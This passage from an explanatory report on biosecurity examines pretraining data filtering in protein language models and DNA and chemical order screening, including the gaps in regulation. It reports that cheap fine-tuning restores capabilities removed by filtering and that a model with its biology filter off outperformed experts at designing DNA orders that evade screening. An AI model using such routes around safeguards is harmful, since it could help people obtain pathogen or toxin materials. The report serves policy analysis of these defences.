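*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested this safeguard by training ESM-2 protein models of five sizes with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but hardly changed their results on other proteins. The decline was greater in larger models. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, the average correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements fell by 0.124.

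Most of that drop came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For the family that includes influenza, the drop was only 0.018. So a filter can look effective on average while having little effect for a virus that people worry about. Further training also restored the lost abilities for no more than about $80 in computing, even for the largest model. The researchers already had the excluded data, as would many others, because scientists share viral sequences openly for good reasons.

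Nobody has made the same comparison for Evo 2, since no unfiltered version exists. Other researchers have improved some of its dual-use abilities by training it on viral genomes its developers had excluded, but they can't tell how much the original filtering achieved. Leaving out the data was still sensible because it had few drawbacks and stops casual misuse, but it can't be relied on to stop anyone with modest skills and a small budget.

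### Checking orders for DNA and chemicals

Someone who gets dangerous advice from a downloaded model still has to obtain the materials. Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. These checks work the same way whether the plan came from Claude, K3 or a textbook. Screening is therefore the most obvious use of the time gained from restrictions.

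Screening DNA orders also has gaps. A laboratory with a benchtop DNA synthesiser may not need a supplier, and comparing orders with known threats can miss a new design. One of SecureBio's tests measures whether models can design orders that such a comparison would miss. An early version of GPT-5.5, with OpenAI's biology filter off, beat the median human expert on the group of tasks that includes this test. The model partly or completely refused 23% of the attempts at this test. Suppliers will need methods for predicting what a sequence would do, such as those Fourth Eon is building.

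In the United States, a 2024 federal framework made buying from suppliers that screen a condition of federal research funding. A presidential order in May 2025 called for officials to revise or replace it. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced on 4 February 2026, would legally require suppliers to screen. NTI considers the bill the most significant recent policy development. By most of the estimates above, open models have already caught up with the best hosted models of February 2026.

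The UK issued voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding rules in its Biotech Act in December 2025, but the European Parliament and the member states must agree to them. With rules this uneven, a determined buyer can order from a supplier that doesn't screen.

The law on chemicals is older and more developed. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges its members to control the most dangerous agents and their main ingredients. In the UK, members of the public need a licence to buy certain poisons and ingredients for explosives, and sellers have to report suspicious purchases. EU law has similar rules for explosives ingredients, though they don't cover poisons in general. The US weakened its controls in July 2023, when Congress let the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards lapse. The standards had required high-risk sites to protect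 dangerous chemicals from theft and from buyers with false credentials.
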